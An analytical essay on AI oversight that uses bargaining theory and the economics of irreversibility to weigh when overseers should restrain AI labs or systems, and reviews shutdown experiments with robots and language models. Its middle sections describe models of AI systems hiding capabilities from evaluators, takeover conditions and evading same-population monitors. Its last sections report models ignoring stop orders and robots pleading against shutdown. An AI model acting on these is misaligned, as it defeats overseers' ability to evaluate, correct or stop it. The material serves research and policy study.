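The model's parts correspond fairly well to AI oversight:

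| Svolik's model | A government overseeing an AI lab | A developer overseeing an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dictator | The lab | The AI system |
| Backers who can remove him | Regulators, legislators and courts | Executives, the board and engineers |
| A step that adds to his power | A public contract, or a new group of customers willing to lobby | Access to more tools, or a task that staff no longer know how to do |
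| Why backers see it only dimly | Confidential contracts and unpublished test results | Imperfect tests and internal workings that nobody fully understands |
| A coup | Restricting or closing the lab | Retraining or withdrawing the system |
| The point where the threat fails | Closure would do more harm than the government will accept | Withdrawal would cost more than the developer will accept |

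Overseers of AI should, however, be less afraid to act than a dictator's generals. Plotters who fail in a coup may go to prison or die, but a regulator that loses in court can usually try again. A regulator can also act openly and with legal authority, whereas a dictator's backers have to conspire in secret.

A dictator's backers lose whatever power he gains, whereas a lab's growth can benefit its overseers. A government may want the tax revenue, for example, and hospitals may want the software. Overseers could therefore be slow to object, and sometimes they would be right not to object.

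Finally, the dictator chooses to gather power, so a threat can deter him. An AI system may become hard to withdraw without seeking power, as when the hospital cut its night staff. Threatening the system wouldn't prevent that, but rules about staffing might.

### Bargaining between humans and AI

Some researchers have applied the theory of war directly to AI systems. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers systems that have goals that conflict with humans' goals, plan strategically and are about as powerful as humans. It excludes much stronger systems because a party that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain.

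Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be especially serious in this case:

- **Disagreement about who would win.** People have trouble measuring AI capabilities, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. Each side might also bluff.
- **Shifts in power.** AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may help to improve one another. Humans would then have reason to doubt that an AI system would keep to an agreement.
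- **A lack of shared limits.** Countries at war can agree to spare each other's civilians or stop at a river. AI systems may have no civilians or territory, so there would be fewer obvious places to stop.

The second cause makes an off switch unusually hard to bargain over. A system that agrees to have one immediately weakens its position in every later negotiation. A limit on self-improvement raises the same problem, since any improvement humans allow also shifts power. A lab might resist giving a regulator authority to halt its training runs for similar reasons, even if it had no objection to the regulator's current policies.

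Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. Other suggestions include giving AI systems property and contract rights and letting them take part in democratic institutions. The argument is about future systems that could organise themselves well enough to fight, and much of it relies on analogies with human wars. Goldstein gives reasons why bargaining might fail but doesn't estimate how likely it is to fail.

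### Two sources of human leverage

Some economists and AI company leaders have said they hope that humans and AI will continue to need each other, so the relationship will stay good for both. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines this hope by asking whether humans would remain at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI didn't care about them.

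In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as before. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. The remaining fraction, 1 − θ, depends on humans and is their first source of leverage. An AI that cares only about its own goal won't give humans more resources than their help is worth to it.

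The second source is the damage that humans could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni writes this as γ, a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI will prefer an agreement that leaves humans better off than before only if:

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

In Mohseni's main illustration, x_h is one-third. If the AI would keep 40% of its productivity without humans, human help is worth 0.6, which is enough because it exceeds one-third. If the AI would keep 80%, human help is worth only 0.2, and humans would also need to be able to do damage worth more than 0.13.

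That damage matters less as the AI grows because it becomes a smaller share of the AI's total output. Destroying 100 units is a serious threat to an AI that produces 200 but a minor one to an AI that produces 2,000.

Humans may not get a good agreement even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if no agreement were reached, which could be less than they had before AI. They might lose a conflict, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. In the main illustration, the AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence. Humans already fall below their earlier standard of living when the AI would keep about a third of its productivity without them, although an agreement that benefits both sides remains possible until that share reaches two-thirds.

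Mohseni also proves that having more to lose from failed bargaining never increases humans' share. Even if nobody ever proposes a shutdown, an overseer that would suffer badly from one may therefore get worse terms.

Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are. Mohseni also advises people to preserve their ability to impose costs on AI, since that will be their only leverage once AI no longer depends on them.

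### Halting, hiding and chokepoints

Mohseni adds a commitment problem like Fearon's. In a two-period version of the model, humans can halt the development of more independent AI and keep their current agreement. They halt if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them. Sometimes both sides would gain from continuing on better terms, but the AI can't credibly promise those terms. If it could, humans would halt only when halting was efficient.

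Making the AI care somewhat about humans doesn't necessarily solve this. Mohseni measures alignment by α, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. In one example, across many combinations of the later AI's independence and bargaining power, humans halted wastefully in 65% of combinations when α was 0 and 86% when it was 0.8. The share fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Moderate alignment gave humans a better agreement in the first period, so they had more to protect by halting.

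The percentages depend on the example's numbers and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a fairly friendly AI could give its overseers more reason to stop progress than a hostile one would. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt development, because humans would later have to negotiate those terms from a weaker position.

Humans also have to know when to halt. Suppose that they would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, and that such systems are not too common. A capable system can hide its abilities in a test, at some cost, and the evaluators catch it with probability η. If continuing is worth V to the system, Mohseni shows that every highly capable system hides whenever:

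cost of hiding < (1 − η)V

For example, if V is 10 and evaluators catch 40% of attempts, a system will hide unless doing so costs at least 6. If they catch 90%, a cost of 1 is enough to deter it. Better detection could therefore make the tests informative again.

In this model, systems that care about humans also hide their abilities, because they value continuing to operate. An overseer that caught a system hiding its abilities would therefore learn that the system was capable, but not whether it was dangerous. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

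A corrigible system wouldn't hide, because corrigibility rules out deceiving its overseers. Mohseni's aligned systems care about human welfare but aren't bound by that constraint. The result is therefore a reason to want AI systems to be honest as well as well-intentioned. A lab could similarly be tempted to understate its results if a regulator restricted any lab whose models passed a capability threshold.

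Bad AI systems may spread faster than good ones if good systems leave resources to humans and bad ones keep them. Suppose good systems leave humans 20% of their resources, and monitors catch bad systems 60% of the time and take half of what they have. The expected penalty is 30%, more than the 20% that good systems give up, so bad systems would die out if they started out rare. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as bad systems spread. Once more than a third of the systems are bad, they take over. Mohseni recommends penalties at least as large as what good systems give up, and monitors from outside the population they watch.

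Another result is that if several identical groups can supply something an AI system needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed, no matter how badly the system needs it. Only a group or coalition that controls something the system can't get elsewhere can demand a better agreement.

By the same reasoning, ten countries that compete to host a lab's data centres may have little influence over the lab, even though it needs data centres. They would have more if they agreed on common conditions. A single country that controlled the supply of advanced chips might have a lot of influence, but could use it for its own benefit. Mohseni therefore recommends asking whether control over computing would make AI safer and who would benefit from that control.

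### What Mohseni assumes

These results follow from the model, but the model doesn't establish that human leverage will fade. Mohseni assumes that, as AI becomes more capable:

- it becomes less dependent on humans;
- the damage humans can do becomes smaller relative to its output;
- humans have more to lose if bargaining fails;
- its bargaining power grows.

The first assumption could be wrong if new kinds of human work keep appearing. Mohseni acknowledges this and argues that the results cover both cases. If AI remained dependent on humans, an agreement that benefited both could last.

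Another assumption is that AI goals are insatiable, so that more capable systems value extra resources more and more relative to humans. The claim that alignment must become almost perfect depends on this assumption. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameters. Near-perfect alignment (α of at least 0.9) was necessary in about 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. The result about bad systems spreading depends on a separate assumption, that systems which keep more resources multiply faster.

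The model also treats the AI population mostly as one party with consistent preferences. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it. This reading is probably more useful for current oversight. The second party would then be a lab, which may come to depend less on the public.

### Promises, rights and alignment

One reply to these arguments is that the rising side can make its promises credible. Fearon points out that it may want to give up some of its new strength, because that could prevent an attack. Similarly, a lab could make it easy for customers to move to a rival, so that the lab would be easier to restrain later, whatever it wanted by then. A promise to cooperate with future regulators would be weaker, because the lab could break it once it had more support.

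Some experimental evidence supports the basic theory. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the chance of winning a fight shifted towards the rising side. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced fighting. However, a laboratory game has much smaller stakes than a decision to close a major company.

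Another proposal is to give AI systems legal rights. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that rights to make contracts and own property would let humans and AI systems trade repeatedly, so each side would lose future gains if it turned on the other. But they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

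Mohseni objects that the rights Salib and Goldstein propose work only while the AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the agreement. Courts could penalize a breach, but someone would have to enforce their rulings against a very powerful AI. Even while the agreement holds, rights could make intervention harder, because an AI system with property could pay lawyers and lobbyists, and a developer might need a legal justification to shut it down. The proposal could therefore reduce the risk of conflict while giving up some of the control that overseers have now.

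If AI systems cared enough about humans, bargaining power would matter much less. Mohseni agrees and treats alignment as the only lasting solution once human leverage is gone. How much alignment is enough depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems have insatiable goals. An AI with limited goals might give up little by keeping humans comfortable, or might leave them alone because it didn't want what they had.

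People who want to be able to correct the AI may not be satisfied with comfort alone. Mohseni shows that, even if an AI's goals are limited, the better correction works, the more the AI must care about humans to accept it, because effective correction is more likely to interfere with its goals. An overseer with a weak off switch might therefore meet less resistance than one with a reliable switch.

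### Provoking the conflict

Preparing to act early can also give the other side a reason to act first. Goldstein notes that a rising power may strike first if it expects a preventive attack.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice for an AI system that earns one unit of reward at each step. If it remains under human control, humans may shut it down at any step with probability p. It can instead pay a one-time cost, C, to take control and remove the risk. The system values each future step at a fraction γ of the one before (a different γ from Mohseni's), so it takes control if:

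C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, the system takes control whenever it would lose less than about 49 units by doing so. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1%, the threshold falls to about 8. A system that would lose 20 units would therefore take control under the stricter overseer but cooperate with the more lenient one.

Saklakov then lets the overseer respond. If the system would lose nothing by taking control, peace isn't stable, because the overseer expects a takeover and shuts the system down first. Both sides can cooperate if the system would lose by taking control and the overseer knows this. Saklakov warns that people might shut down even a well-aligned system if they didn't trust it.

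In the model, an attempt to take control always succeeds, which may make confrontation look more attractive than it is in practice. Power also doesn't grow over time, so the model can't show whether a system would do better to wait. The overseer can only trust the system or shut it down, while a real overseer could also restrict its access or run more tests.

Those intermediate measures matter because they can change C without changing p. Strong security raises C by making it harder to take control, and it doesn't require the overseer to shut systems down more often. Threatening more shutdowns raises p but not C, which makes a misaligned system more likely to rebel. An overseer that doubts its security would hold would be safer improving it before announcing a stricter shutdown policy.

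A lab can't take control of a government in this way, but it can act before an expected restriction takes effect. If a regulator announced limits on labs that would start in two years, labs could spend that time signing long contracts and recruiting customers to lobby for them. The announcement could then speed up the growth in dependencies and allies that the regulator hoped to prevent.

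## When to act on weak evidence: a model and a dispute

An overseer with weak evidence of danger can often get better evidence by waiting. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and other undeveloped land worked out the value of waiting for better information. Their reasoning can favour either waiting or acting early, depending on which choice is harder to reverse.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a city could build on a forest and gain 10. The public will value the preserved forest at either 0 or 18, with equal probability, and the city will find out which next year. The average is 9, so a planner who compares averages builds now.

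But the city can wait a year and lose only 1 in use of the buildings. If the forest turns out to be worth 18, the city keeps it. Otherwise the city builds and gains 9. Waiting is therefore worth 13.5 on average, compared with 10 for building immediately. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

A planner who ignores what the city might learn will build too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed this. Henry's example was a ring road through public forests around Paris.

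The original result covers all-or-nothing choices with linear benefits. Economists have since disagreed about choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that exceptions to the result are probably unimportant in practice.

### When delay is the irreversible choice

Irreversibility favours waiting when a city is deciding whether to build on a forest, because it can still build later. With pollution, waiting can be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a lake whose trout may never return after the pollution stops, because another fish has taken their place. An authority that controls the pollution early can allow it again if it learns that the lake was safe.

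Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if an authority that fails to act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. If the authority doesn't act in that period, information that arrives afterward has no value, because it can't change the decision. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to act during a critical period.

An intervention window can close even while reversing course remains physically possible, if reversing would never be worthwhile. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a steel mill beside a lake. Its owners could convert it into a bowling alley but might never find it worthwhile to do so.

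The case for acting now is less clear if the critical period is still some way off, because the authority may learn enough in the meantime and still act in time. The eventual loss of the chance to intervene is therefore not enough to justify acting now.

Many decisions involve both kinds of irreversibility. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that pollution can do lasting damage, but also that a company can't recover the money it spends on expensive filters. Similarly, if a regulator closes an AI lab and later learns that the lab was safe, the staff might already have moved elsewhere.

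In Pindyck's example, a policy to end a source of pollution costs $2 billion and has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should adopt it now. In ten years, society will learn whether the harm per ton is 50% higher or 50% lower than it seems today. It could wait and then adopt the policy only if the harm turns out to be high.

| Case | Advantage of waiting | Advantage of acting now | Better choice |
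| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollution lasts longer | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| Harm per ton is more uncertain, with the same average | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

Greater uncertainty favours waiting because society adopts the policy whether or not it waits if the harm turns out to be high. The choice therefore depends on how much society would regret having paid for the policy if the harm turned out to be low. But this assumes that the policy will work as well in ten years as it does today. An overseer whose chance to intervene is running out can't assume that, so it also has to consider what happens if late action fails.

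### A threshold for acting early

A simple model shows how much this matters. An overseer thinks there is a probability p that an AI lab's next system is dangerous. It has two options:

- It can intervene now, which costs c₁ and removes the danger, if there is one.
- It can wait until it learns the truth. If the system is safe, it does nothing and loses nothing. If the system is dangerous, it intervenes at a cost of c₂, which includes the shutdown cost. Late intervention works with probability s, and if it fails, the danger causes a loss of L.

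Waiting costs nothing if the system is safe. If it is dangerous, waiting costs c₂ + (1 − s)L on average. The overseer should therefore intervene now if c₁ < p(c₂ + (1 − s)L), or:

p > c₁ / (c₂ + (1 − s)L)

Suppose early intervention costs 1, late intervention costs 5, and a failure costs 100.

| Chance that late intervention works | Average cost of waiting if the danger is real | Threshold for acting now | False alarms at the threshold |
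| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 in 5 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.067 | 14 in 15 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.018 | 54 in 55 |

If late intervention always works, the overseer should wait unless the probability of danger is at least one in five. A one-in-ten chance that late intervention will fail lowers the threshold to one in fifteen.

An overseer that acted at exactly that threshold would be wrong fourteen times out of fifteen. Over fifteen cases, it would lose 15 in total by intervening early each time. If it waited instead, it would lose nothing in fourteen cases and an average of 15 in the other, so the two policies have the same expected loss. A long list of false alarms is therefore compatible with good judgement, although a reckless overseer would produce one too.

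Growing dependence on a lab can lower the threshold even if the overseer can always stop the lab. If late intervention always works but the loss it causes rises from 5 to 15, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.067, just as it does when late intervention starts to fail one time in ten. With these numbers, the threshold can't fall below 0.01, because once late intervention would cause a larger loss than it prevents on average, the overseer lets the danger happen and loses 100.

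The threshold also depends on how quickly evidence arrives compared with how quickly late intervention becomes less likely to work. If the overseer will learn the truth within a year, and late intervention will still have a 99% chance of working, the threshold is 0.17. If the evidence takes five years and that chance falls to 50%, the threshold is 0.018. An overseer facing the same danger might reasonably wait in the first case and act in the second.

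Waiting may not reveal whether the danger is real. If late intervention works 90% of the time but the overseer misses one real danger in ten until it is too late, the average loss from waiting rises from 15 to 23.5, and the threshold falls to 0.043.

The model's biggest practical weakness is that nobody can estimate p this precisely from weak evidence. The difference between 2% and 7% could decide whether an overseer should act, and two sensible experts could easily disagree by more than that. Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, because an overseer that waits is also relying on a guess about which side of the threshold p falls on.

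### False alarms and failed interventions

So far, a false alarm has cost only the price of the intervention. But it might also make courts, legislators and the public less willing to support the overseer next time. Suppose a false alarm reduces the chance that the overseer's next intervention will work from 0.9 to 0.7. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will face another real danger of the same size, the false alarm costs it a further 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 5. Calling this extra cost k, the threshold becomes:

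p > (c₁ + k) / (c₂ + (1 − s)L + k)

If late intervention works nine times in ten, the threshold rises from 0.067 to 6/20, or 0.30. The overseer should then ignore many warnings that it would otherwise act on. If late intervention works only half the time, the threshold is 0.10.

An early intervention that succeeds may also look like a false alarm, because the public never sees the harm it prevented. If the overseer loses credibility whether or not the danger was real, the threshold in the nine-in-ten case rises to 6/15, or 0.40. An overseer therefore benefits from evidence that a danger was real, even after dealing with it.

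Early intervention can also fail, perhaps because the overseer doesn't yet understand the danger. Let e be the probability that early intervention works. If it fails, the outcome depends on whether the overseer can try again.

**No second chance.** A weak law might satisfy the public and stop legislators from passing a better one. The threshold is then c₁ / (c₂ + (e − s)L). If late intervention works 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.10 when early intervention works 95% of the time and 0.20 when it also works 90% of the time. If early intervention works less than 86% of the time, the overseer should wait even if certain that the danger is real.

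If the overseer can try again later, the threshold is c₁ / (e(c₂ + (1 − s)L)). If early intervention works half the time (e = 0.5), the threshold rises only from 0.067 to 0.13.

A poor early measure is therefore far less worrying if it does not prevent a better one later. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench an ineffective intervention, which would be more serious than wasting money because it could block the better measure.

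### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the threshold model, evidence arrives without a specified cause. In practice, it may arrive because time passes or because people use the technology. Economists who make different assumptions about this have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back.

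As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 27%, and after twenty years to about 12%.

Under their main assumptions, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

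αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology. It depends on the harm, δ, the rates at which the new and old technologies improve, gₙ and gₒ, and society's discount rate, ρ.

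If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero, and so would the whole right side. Each sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. In this model, the only reason for caution is that the technology may be hard to withdraw later.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that, because some sectors can't switch back after adopting a new technology, adoption should start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, since a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. A short delay also loses little when most of the benefits are far in the future. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to temporarily ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

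In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They say this is mostly for simplicity, but add that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Delaying adoption then postpones the evidence as well as the benefits, so faster adoption is generally better. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

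Fisher and Hanemann anticipated this disagreement in a 1986 footnote. They wrote that the case for controlling pollution is weaker if leaving it uncontrolled would produce useful information, and stronger if controlling it would.

The same difference changes the loss from early intervention in the threshold model. If evidence comes with time, a regulator can pause an AI system, learn that it is safe and lift the pause. But a pause produces no evidence when evidence comes only from use, so a pause prompted by a false alarm could last indefinitely. If this raises the loss from 1 to 4, and late intervention works nine times in ten, the threshold rises from 0.067 to 0.27.

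But use also creates dependencies. Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that it always will be. They suggest schools might be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. In education, people might therefore discover the harm only by using AI widely, and by then be unable to stop easily.

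In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that the effects of AI may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments instead of a pause. These would produce some evidence without making everyone dependent on AI. For example, a trial in ten schools could show whether pupils learn less with AI tools, but not what happens to a country's labour market when every school uses the same tools.

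### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The guarantee covers all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of risk-seeking that the model allows. The company can go more slowly than the cap permits if it privately learns something worrying, and because it is more eager to scale than society is, society also benefits when it does so.

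The regulator might also decide that a strict rule announced today is no longer worth enforcing once the technology has spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. This avoids one version of the commitment problem, but the model assumes that the cap holds once set, so a lab can't recruit customers to lobby for a higher one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

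Writing in June 2026, they also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. Their reasons are that more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and that further scaling had taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling support Gans's view of learning. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence against the letter, because in the threshold model most early interventions look unnecessary in hindsight even when the overseer was right to make them. It still justifies lowering p somewhat.

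### How much evidence to demand

Policymakers disagree about how strong the evidence should be before they restrict AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma but make no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Some want a high standard of evidence before policymakers act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. It proposes that researchers and policymakers classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each one, list the possible policies, and plan which to use under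 different conditions.

The best argument for this position is that a strong restriction does a lot of harm if it is mistaken. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence aren't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, an overseer can't simply estimate p and compare it with a threshold.

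Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence first tends to favour delay, partly because the available evidence is biased:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- **Some harms are hard to measure.** Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias is harder to detect and can remain after training has removed the obvious kind.
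- **A good record can mislead.** The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39% of the time.
- **Industry influences research.** AI companies fund and employ many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 article had company affiliations that it didn't list.

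The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

These examples show that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but in all of them the warnings turned out to be right. They can't show how often overseers should act on weak warnings, because that also depends on how many warnings were wrong. The undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to examine the 2024 article closely, but they don't refute it.

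Casper and colleagues' most useful point is that different rules need different amounts of evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent because these produce the missing evidence.

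They list fifteen such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required developers to document shutdown procedures. The European Union had a partial requirement, and Brazil had proposed one.

The threshold model supports this distinction. A reporting rule may help an overseer find a danger while intervention still works, though it doesn't remove the danger. Suppose such a rule imposes a burden of 0.1 and raises the chance that late intervention works from 0.5 to 0.9. It reduces the expected loss by 40 if the danger is real, so an overseer that plans to wait should adopt it if the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 400. If the burden were 4, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 10. Casper and colleagues consider the burden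 of their measures small, partly because leading developers had already promised to take some of them.

Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do. The two groups therefore disagree less about collecting evidence than about whether and how soon to require it by law.

The choice is harder if only a strong restriction would work and the evidence for it is still weak. Suppose a restriction costs 10 now instead of 1, with the other numbers unchanged. If late intervention would work nine times in ten, the overseer should act now only if the probability of danger is above 67%, which is close to the high standard that Bommasani and colleagues want. If late intervention would work only half the time, the threshold is 18%. The right standard of evidence for a strong restriction therefore depends heavily on how fast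 the chance to intervene is shrinking, which neither group estimates.

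## Experiments on switching systems off and on doing without them

The human in the off-switch game presses the switch whenever stopping the robot does more good than harm. Real people may also hesitate because they like a machine or feel sorry for it, and an overseer who leaves it running for that reason in effect becomes its ally.

### Asking people to switch off a robot

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) studied this hesitation in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*. They had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with a small robot called iCat. The robot gave good suggestions to some players and poor ones to others, and it was either polite or pushy. The participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to.

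Forty-nine people took part, and the researchers could use results from 38. All of them switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average with the polite, helpful robot and 11.8 seconds with the pushy, unhelpful one. But each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The robot also begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

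Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether people are less willing to switch off a robot that objects. Each of 85 people spent about ten minutes planning a week with a humanoid robot called Nao and answering its questions. With some people the robot joked and talked about itself, and with others it stuck to the task. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected and said it was scared.

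When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. Whether the robot had been sociable made no clear difference to this decision. Among the people who switched it off, the objection roughly doubled the average delay, from 4.7 to 10 seconds.

Some of the 13 people who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they left it on because they had the choice, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of pressing something wrong.

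Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, and all of them did, whereas Horstmann's were only given the option and had no particular reason to use it. The robots and tasks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a plea matters most when the case for stopping is weak. An overseer with weak evidence of danger is more like Horstmann's participants. But a delay of a few seconds would matter very little to a company deciding whether to retire a product.

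The way a machine shuts down also affects how people feel about it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws in front of an industrial robot arm for about two minutes and then switch it off. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, while for the rest the arm slowly folded itself up first. Of the 20 who saw the abrupt stop, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the gradual stop.

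Oberlender and Erel measured reactions to the shutdown and didn't test whether people would refuse to carry it out. Still, their result suggests that some of the discomfort comes from design choices that a manufacturer could change. A manufacturer that wanted customers to keep its product running could use the finding to make shutdown more uncomfortable.

People secretly controlled the robots in all three experiments. No one seems to have published a repeat with a language model, which could hold a real conversation and argue against being switched off. The participants had also spent ten minutes or less with the robots. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year may be much more attached to it, and some users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

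### Telling AI models to stop

Researchers have also tested whether AI models accept their own shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, gave seven models recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted an order to stop, and had the models continue from there. The order came in six versions, including a plain request to stop, a warning about the budget, and a notice that someone had cancelled the task. In the main test, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from an authorised operator.

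Across 63,000 tests, most models nearly always stopped. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of standard programming problems, 3.6% on a second set called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open-weight model, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

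Removing the signature check made most models less likely to stop. Biyani and colleagues also tested whether the models would stop for unauthorised requests they could not check. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
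| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check on stop orders, outsiders can easily sabotage a model that stops for everyone, while a model that distrusts orders may ignore its real operator. Without the check, Claude Fable 5 almost never stopped for an unauthorised request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine order on this set of tasks. A fairly simple change to the software around a model can therefore make it much easier to stop.

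In 77% of the failures without the check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for more time. An overseer that looked only for open refusals would miss these cases.

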